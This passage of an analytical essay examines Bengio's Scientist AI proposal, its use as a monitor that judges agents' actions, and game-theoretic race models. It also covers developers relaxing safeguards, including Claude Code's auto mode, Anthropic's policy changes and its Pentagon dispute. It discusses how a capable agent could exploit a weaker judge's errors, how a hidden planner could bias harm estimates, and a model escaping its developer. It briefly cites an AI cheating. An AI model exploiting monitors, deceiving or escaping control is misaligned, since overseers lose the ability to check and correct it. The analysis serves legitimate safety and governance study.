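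The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted the claim because companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their current method. His answer explains why companies might overlook a good design, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI is a good design.

The design also excludes reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in AI. Bengio would instead train the model on records of what agents did and what happened next. The PivotRL experiments give some reason for caution, because training on recorded examples often made agents worse at other tasks. But those agents learned to copy actions, while Scientist AI would learn to predict the consequences of actions, which may carry over better to new tasks.

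### Judging another system's actions

At LawZero's launch in June 2025, Bengio said that people did not need agents to benefit from AI, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. By April 2026 he accepted that the world was demanding agents, and he offered two ways to supply them.

The first is to let companies use ordinary agents, with Scientist AI judging the agents' proposed actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate software layer compares the forecast with preset safety limits. The judge only has to predict, so it needs no goals of its own.

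The 2026 paper gives a rule for blocking. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a given harm if the action goes ahead and $p_0$ the probability if it doesn't. The system blocks the action when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where people choose the threshold $\alpha$. The comparison with doing nothing is useful in maintenance work. A patch with a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm should go ahead if leaving the security hole open carries a 5 percent chance.

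A judge that makes few mistakes can still block a lot of useful work. If agents propose 10,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful, a judge that wrongly rejects 1 percent of the useful actions blocks about 100 of them. If it also catches 9 of the harmful ones, staff see about 11 false alarms for every harmful action caught, and they may start approving blocked actions out of habit. Raising the threshold for blocking would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

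If each maintenance job takes 20 actions, those 10,000 actions make up 500 jobs, and about 18 percent of the jobs include at least one wrongly blocked action. If an engineer spends 12 minutes on each of these actions, that adds \$2,000 a day, or \$4 per job. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that building a judge as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing needed. The table assumes that running costs double as well, and it leaves out the cost of the agent's mistakes.

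| Version of the service | Cost per job today | Cost per job if computing is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, with an engineer approving each change | \$30 | \$21 |
| Agent without a judge | \$24 | \$2.40 |
| Agent with an equally expensive judge | \$52 | \$8.80 |

At today's prices, the agent with the judge costs much more than the restricted version. If computing becomes cheaper, it costs less than half as much as the restricted version, because the judge mainly uses computing, while the restricted version's approvals mainly use an engineer's time. In both cases, the company still has a reason to leave the judge out, because the agent is cheaper without it.

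A smaller judge would cost less, but Bengio has said different things about how capable it must be. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that at the launch he wanted it to be "at least as smart" as the agent. In April 2026 he thought it could use less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. He also warned that an agent much smarter than its judge could find harmful actions that the judge wrongly accepts. A small judge may therefore catch ordinary mistakes but be too weak to stop a capable agent that looks for the judge's errors.

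### Building an agent on the predictor

Bengio's second answer is to build the agent from the Predictor itself. A program would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. It would then choose the action most likely to achieve the goal among those whose risk of harm is within the safety limit.

Such a program tends to find the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, and the Predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan as safe. A program that chose at random would pick that plan one time in 1,000. But if the plan also looks the most effective, perhaps because it cuts corners, this program will pick it every time. To prevent this, Bengio proposes training one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and keeping it from favouring actions whose harm it cannot estimate reliably.

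Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics behind the Predictor could give this agent the same kind of guarantee. But the 2026 paper excludes agents built on the Predictor, and he thought the full agent might take years. He also expected the agent to need about as much computing as the best existing models. The part of his proposal that would compete directly with ordinary agents is therefore the least developed.

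### What LawZero has proved

LawZero's main published result is a theorem in the 2026 paper about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues imagine sorting randomly initialised Predictors into groups with similar scores on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous and training raises that share no more than a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

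Those numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that the real ones are small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which the training never rewards. The bound follows from its assumptions, but someone would still have to show that a real network satisfies them. The bound also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It concerns only danger, so a Predictor could satisfy it and still be much less useful than an agent.

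### Objections and replies

Stuart Armstrong's worry about tools applies here too, because when someone asks how to reach a goal, the truthful answer may be a plan to build an agent. Bengio replies that the Predictor also estimates the harm from releasing each answer, and the surrounding software withholds the dangerous ones. This safeguard works only while that software stays in place. The 2025 paper concedes that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and reporting the results back, and it calls for security measures and laws to prevent this.

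Another objection is that the approximations may fail at scale, since no computer can calculate exact probabilities for such a large set of theories. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors don't give the model a motive to deceive, and that the model can decline to answer when it is too uncertain. This answers the safety concern better than the performance concern, because the company still has to finish the jobs that the model declines.

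The approximation may be especially poor where verified facts are scarce. Wiblin suggested that a model that learned about truth from mathematics and programs could fail completely at psychology. Bengio expected such a failure to show up as low confidence in the model's answers. The 2026 paper treats success in such subjects as an assumption that experiments still have to test.

A predictor good enough to replace agents may also need to plan. It cannot predict whether a chess move wins without working out the replies, and a network that learns to search for ways to reach goals might use that ability for its own goals. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would have to bias many harm estimates in a coordinated way, which would worsen its training score. They admit that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations.

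Under the Scientist AI proposal, separate software that people can inspect would do any deliberate planning, but this could be slow. A job with three options at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences, far too many to check one by one. The software would need a good way to choose which few to try, which ordinary agents learn through practice.

Agents can also run experiments. Bengio replies that a good predictor can calculate which experiment would be most informative. Another program could then run it, as in the earlier search for a bug. This would recover much of the agents' advantage, though the model's weights would not reflect the results until developers retrained it.

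Even if the design works, it may come too late. Wiblin reports that critics think frontier AI is advancing too quickly, and costs too much to develop, for Scientist AI to catch up. Bengio plans to start by retraining an existing model into a rough judge and releasing it, then pursue the stronger guarantees later.

### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a prototype, or any benchmark results or other comparisons with ordinary agents. In April, Bengio described two planned tests. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would retrain a larger existing model and track its honesty and ability as training continued.

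LawZero had already found a problem with the second test. Most open-weight models scored worse on benchmarks after a little retraining on any data. Bengio attributed this to the original developers having fitted their models too closely to the benchmarks. To separate this effect from any drop caused by his method, LawZero could retrain another copy of the model on ordinary data for the same length of time.

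To settle the claim, researchers would have to train Scientist AI and an ordinary model on the same raw data with the same amount of computing, and repeat this at several sizes. They would give the ordinary model its usual reinforcement learning and build an agent on the Predictor. Both agents would then forecast events that happened after the training data ended and do software jobs that take hours or days. The researchers would have to count the resources used for every sampled explanation and all human review, and treat any job that either system declined as unfinished.

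Bengio's claim would have strong support if the Predictor's agent continued to match the ordinary agent on the long jobs as the models grew. If it matched the ordinary agent only at forecasting, companies could use Scientist AI as an adviser or a judge, but they would still have a reason to build ordinary agents.

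## When competition rewards the less safe design

A company that could earn more from an unrestricted agent may still hold back, because serious harm could bring lawsuits, drive away customers or bankrupt it. Its decision depends on the extra profit and on how much of the harm it would have to pay for, and rivals can change both.

### One developer's choice

Let $\Pi$ be the extra profit from the unrestricted system, $q$ the extra chance of a serious failure, and $L_{\text{own}}$ the part of the loss that falls on the developer. A developer that cares only about expected profit prefers the unrestricted system if

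$$\Pi > q \times L_{\text{own}}.$$

Suppose the software-maintenance company expects its agent to earn \$50 million more than the restricted version, but with a 2 percent chance of a failure that would cost the company \$1 billion. The expected loss is \$20 million, so the company still expects to gain \$30 million by choosing the agent. If the same failure would cost society \$10 billion in total, the expected loss is \$200 million. Other people bear \$180 million of that, so the choice is bad for them unless the agent saves customers more than that amount. The company would choose the restricted version only if its own loss from a failure exceeded \$2.5 billion, since 2 percent of that is \$50 million, but a company worth \$1 billion can't lose that much, whatever damages a court awards.

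The company also has to guess the chance of failure. A 5 percent chance of losing \$1 billion would cancel the extra profit. If ten companies make separate estimates, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to build the agent, and it may have the lowest estimate because it underestimated the risk.

Suppose a rival already sells an agent, and the restricted version would lose so many customers that the difference in profit grows to \$200 million. The company would then prefer the agent unless its own loss exceeded \$10 billion, which is the whole cost to society. But society gains little from the extra \$150 million, since most of it is business the company would otherwise lose to its rival.

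### A race to build the first powerful AI

Some researchers expect the first very powerful AI to give its owner a decisive lead, which would make the contest more like a race than an ordinary market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

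A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. The cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

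$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With five teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en-e+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1. Writing $K$ for $en-e+1$, the chance of disaster is

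$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)K} \;\text{ if } \mu < K, \qquad \frac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

If every team knows every capability, the best team wins, and its safety depends on its lead $d$ over the second. It chooses $s = d/e$, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and $e = 0.5$, for example, it chooses 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so it has nothing to gain from the cut. The chance of disaster is

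$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \;\text{ if } \mu < e, \qquad 1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The table applies these formulas with $\mu = 2$ to the numbers of teams and levels of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues plotted.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
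| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Knowing how capable they and their rivals are increases it, because a team that learns it is weak can take risks to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind also takes more risks.

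As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The performance gap enters the model through $\mu$. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets a higher $\mu$ to mean that firms give up a smaller share of their score for a given level of safety. Halving what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. With $e = 1$ and five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, raising $\mu$ from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. A restricted design can therefore reduce the danger considerably even if it remains slightly behind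 in performance.

### Why a firm races although it fears the result

No team in that model can decide that nobody should build the AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask whether firms would race even if they expected the result to be bad for them. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

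A simple lottery shows part of the reason, though it is not their model. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. A firm with no competitors can't improve its chance by spending more. If one of two equal firms spends 1 percent more, its chance rises by about 0.5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does so, its chance rises by about 0.9 percent. Extra spending therefore raises a firm's chance proportionally more in a crowded industry, but if every firm increases its spending by the same percentage, their chances stay the same.

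Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

For example, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent whoever wins. Winning is worth

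$$0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 100 = -20,$$

and losing to a rival is worth −60. The firm would most like nobody to build AGI, which is worth 0. But if someone is going to build it, the firm would rather be the winner.

Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change this. If it costs every firm 1,000, winning is worth −560 and losing is worth −600, so the firm still gains 40 by winning. Tan (2025) calls this the cancellation effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and concludes that a larger shared catastrophe would not deter racers. This conclusion depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. Suppose this firm's system would have a 65 percent chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's only 60 percent. Winning would then be worth −615 and losing −600, so the firm would hold back.

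*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different model and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two firms can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can occur that would end both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge. If it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium but racing no longer is.

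Firms in this model can reduce the danger by pausing, but in Tan's race, which is already under way, waiting doesn't protect a firm. So whether fear restrains a firm depends on whether pausing would make it safer. A leader far ahead of its rivals could expect a pause to help, but one of several equal competitors would have more reason to doubt it.

### Why firms may sincerely ask for common rules

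In this example, two equal firms would each gain 100 from winning and lose 100 in a catastrophe. If both race or both hold back, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90 percent chance. A firm that holds back builds a system with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The table shows a firm's expected gain or loss at two levels of danger from racing. The numbers are illustrative.

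| Chance of catastrophe if the winner raced | Both race | Only this firm holds back | Only the rival holds back | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −40 | −46 | −19 | +35 |
| 20% | +20 | −10 | +53 | +35 |

In both rows, a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too, but both firms would do better if neither raced. A firm can therefore race while sincerely asking for a rule that binds everyone, because the rule would make the prize safer without changing the firm's chance of winning. Bueno de Mesquita drew the same conclusion about AI companies' calls for regulation.

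In this example, the rule needs stronger enforcement when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme. In the 60 percent row, a firm that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back, because breaking the rule would bring it −19 instead of +35. One firm's believable promise might then be enough, which fits the finding in UChicago Harris that a credible commitment by one company can lead others to slow down. In the 20 percent row, breaking the rule brings +53, so neither firm will keep a promise that nobody enforces.

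A firm may also want rules for less admirable reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. So a firm's request for regulation is weak evidence of its motive. Its willingness to accept a rule that costs it more than it costs smaller rivals would be better evidence.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three racing labs that take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that a common limit on the computing they may put into capability research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent. Requiring the labs to spend a quarter of their computing on safety, without limiting their speed, would lower that chance only to 53.6 percent.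 Restraint by one lab alone would also achieve much less than the common limit, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

These figures illustrate how the model works but do not predict what labs will do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their computing into research.

### Spending a safety improvement on speed

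Competing developers might not use more restrictions even if restrictions reduced performance less. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes such a case using the safety-performance tradeoff model by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which developers choose how much safety to give up for a more capable system. A discovery makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but companies then build more capable and riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. This is called risk compensation.

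Suppose the maintenance company handles 1,000 changes a month. An engineer approves half of them, and the agent deploys the other 500 without approval, or 6,000 a year. If one in 6,000 of these causes a serious failure, the company has about one such failure a year, which it considers acceptable.

A better automatic checker now halves the failure rate to one in 12,000. The company could keep its procedures and have one serious failure every two years. Or it could stop having engineers approve the remaining 500 changes, saving \$10,000 a month in their time. If those changes are no riskier than the others, the company will be back to one failure a year, and customers will get faster service but be no safer than before the new checker.

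The company can do this only once, because it then has no approvals left to remove. If another improvement halves the rate again, failures fall to one every two years and stay there. Modeling Cooperation calls the point where further performance is prohibitively expensive the performance boundary. Safety improvements help most when companies already operate at this boundary, as careless ones might. Companies that have been somewhat careful still have room to speed up, so a small improvement may tempt them to take more risk. The model doesn't include the research into still more capable systems that a safety improvement might encourage. Such research would give companies new ways to trade the added safety for performance.

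In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a smaller gap always reduces the danger, because a team has to drop more precautions for the same increase in score. A discovery that makes fast systems safer has the opposite effect on this trade-off, since a team gives up less safety by going fast. So a better-performing restricted design and a better safeguard for unrestricted agents could push competition in different directions.

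Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes improving safety techniques from raising the safety budget, the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety. In the example, the technique improved and the company cut its safety budget. If the company had kept the budget fixed, customers would have received the whole benefit of the improvement.

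### If the performance gap is zero or negative

If the unrestricted system brings no extra profit, $\Pi$ is zero or less, and the developer's inequality can't hold. The developer has no financial reason to choose that system, even if other people would bear all the harm. Competition then favours the restricted design. In the race model, a team that loses no score by taking precautions will choose complete safety, however many rivals it has and however much it hates them.

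At the maintenance service's original prices, this happens once the agent's mistakes cost the company more than \$6 per job. A rival that uses the agent must then accept a lower profit to match the restricted version's price, and tougher competition forces it to switch sooner.

More realistically, some precautions pay for themselves and others don't. A reader's comment on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong model, pointed out that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. Suppose automatic tests cost \$2 per job and save the company \$8 in repairs, while an engineer's approval costs \$20, saves the company \$5 and saves other people \$20. Competition will push every company to run the tests but drop the approval, because the approval loses the company \$15 per job even though it saves society a net \$5. A negative gap for the first few precautions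 therefore doesn't mean that competition will produce a fully restricted design.

Detection can make an unsafe design unprofitable too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, where a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. If that team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it gets 60 percent of the market instead of 50. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, this advantage disappears once the chance of being found out exceeds one in six. However, buyers may struggle to notice such behaviour, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

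### What the models assume

Race models generally assume that cutting safety gives a developer an advantage. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore precautions work faster and pay less. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) argues that reckless development persists even when everyone fears disaster much more than they value winning, but only if recklessness is very effective at beating rivals.

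This assumption has the most evidence, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiments on restrictions, the measured gap could favour either the restricted or the unrestricted system. Those experiments compared finished systems on particular tasks. They did not measure how much sooner a laboratory would reach AGI by cutting corners, which is an input to most race models.

The results also depend on how much a small lead in capability spending improves a player's chance of winning. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts with a model in which whichever of two equal players spends more on capabilities wins outright, then relaxes its unrealistic assumptions. Suppose both players spend half their resources on safety, which gives the winner a 50 percent chance of a good outcome. If one player cuts its safety spending to 49 percent, it is certain to win, and its chance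 of winning with a good outcome rises from 25 to 49 percent. If its chance of winning instead equals its share of total capability spending, the cut makes it only half a percentage point more likely to win. Its chance of winning with a good outcome falls slightly, to 24.7 percent, so it has no reason to make the cut.

Teams' incentives also depend on who a disaster would harm. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls only on the team that ignored safety, which gives that team a direct reason to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Real accidents could be of either kind. A faulty update might ruin one company, while a system nobody could control might harm all of them.

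The models lead to different conclusions about transparency because their assumptions about timing differ. In the Armstrong model, teams choose their safety level once, so they mainly use information about a rival to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain because a firm could build a lead before its rival noticed.

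These assumptions about the prize, the harm and the timing are supported by much less evidence than the performance gap is. Armstrong and colleagues offer no data for theirs, and Gan describes the calibration as a scenario. The models are most relevant to laboratories that expect a decisive advantage from arriving first. A company selling software maintenance will probably share its market with rivals whatever it does, so the developer's inequality is a better guide to its choice.

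## What developers have done under competition

Critics of restricted designs predict that competition will push developers to drop their restrictions, and developers have dropped several since 2023. That alone doesn't prove the critics right, because a company may also relax a restriction because it now thinks the restriction is unnecessary or because customers dislike it.

These explanations lead to different expectations. A developer that drops a restriction because of competition should be willing to keep it if its rivals had to keep it too. A developer that thinks a restriction is unnecessary would drop it even without rivals, and should have tests to support the decision. If a developer drops a restriction because customers dislike it, customers should have been working around it before the change. Demand and competition overlap, since complaints matter most to a company whose customers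 can leave.

### From chatbots to agents

When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026, when it announced a rewrite of that policy, models could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out many steps on their own (Anthropic, 2026). In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic also reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

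This is the largest relaxation, and Gwern predicted it. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because we would expect it under every explanation. The developers had rivals, their customers wanted agents, and they could argue that newer models were safer to leave unsupervised. The history of a single restriction, human approval of each step, is more informative.

### How users treated the approval step

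Claude Code used to require its user's permission before actions such as running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to requiring the user's permission. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

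Many users had stopped paying attention to the requests before Anthropic changed anything. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What users did | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission request | 97% of requests |
| Started with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Had ever switched off the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
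| Had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance | 49.5% of active command-line users |

Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. People also gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. After 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent, according to Cosmic, a software vendor's blog. Some of that rise may be because users who trusted the agent were more likely to keep using it.

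Anthropic also tested how well people review the requests. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Human review added almost nothing to the classifier. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. People and the classifier seem to have been somewhat prone to missing the same commands, although 6 is a small number to judge from. The same problem limits Monroe's stacked checks.

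The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a live database. Anthropic designed the study and benefits if customers accept the result. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

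Customer demand explains this relaxation best. Users had already abandoned the restriction, and rivalry between developers can't easily explain why people approve more freely as they gain experience with the same product. Belief also played a part, since Anthropic published its tests and replaced the old check with another. Competition may have added some pressure, since OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had its own automatic review mode, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25 percent more proposed code changes.

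So a design that depends on approval can fail even without competition. But this evidence concerns quick decisions about single commands. Users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. The engineer in the software-maintenance service, who spends 12 minutes on each change, is doing something closer to reading a plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

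### Safety policies that mention rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

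The promise about overall risk is easier to keep for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives criminals whatever help they want, OpenAI could loosen its own filters without helping them much more. But a model that breaks out of its developer's computers does damage of its own. If one such model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second developer that is just as careless raises the chance of at least one disaster to about 2 percent.

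OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. In 2026 it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The clause is evidence that the company expected competition to matter, but not that competition has removed a safeguard.

Anthropic's change went further. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, from the first version, this meant pausing if the protections were not ready before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever others do, and a more demanding one for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July,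 Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

The policy gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes had not arisen. It gave up the pledge because it expected to be in that position later.

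The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
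- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. If four competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show that their risks are contained, the chance that all four can is only 41 percent. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one.

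This case separates the explanations better than the other cases do. A company that had decided the old protections were unnecessary would be unlikely to recommend stricter ones to the whole industry. There is also no sign that customers asked for the change, and few of them would notice a promise about future training. The remaining explanation is competition, which also fits the theory. Anthropic has promised to wait when it is far ahead, which is when a pause is most likely to help.

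Competition was only part of the reason. Anthropic wrote in February that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also wrote that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, so even a developer with no rivals would have had trouble keeping that part of the pledge. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the strictest level of security as "currently not possible" and probably requiring help from national security agencies.

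Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it said it could maintain on its own "at reasonable costs". It dropped the promise about future measures that might be far more expensive. A company weighing extra profit against the harm it would have to pay for would probably do the same.

Competition has also led developers to adopt restrictions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have now done so. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top". But these frameworks are easy to adopt, because each company writes its own and can change it later.

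### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The clearest case of pressure from a buyer is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic signed a \$200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Two months later, according to the company's court petition, the department insisted that Anthropic's model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

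The department refused to accept those two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

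The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding it both invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional punishment for the company's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, a ruling that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for the Pentagon.

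According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges in Washington concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its views on AI safety, had prompted the order. The department argued that Claude was unreliable because it had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited.

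Amodei also says that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He fears that a weapon without human control will make a terrible mistake, while the department fears that a restricted model will stop working when soldiers need it. A military buyer could therefore consider a restricted model much worse than an unrestricted one, even if the two do equally well on every ordinary task.

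These limits apply to how a customer uses the model, not to the model's memory or tools. But the ban on autonomous warfare resembles a requirement for human approval, and the dispute shows what such a requirement can cost a developer. The contract was worth only about 1.2 percent of the \$16.29 billion Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The loss of business from defence contractors could be larger.

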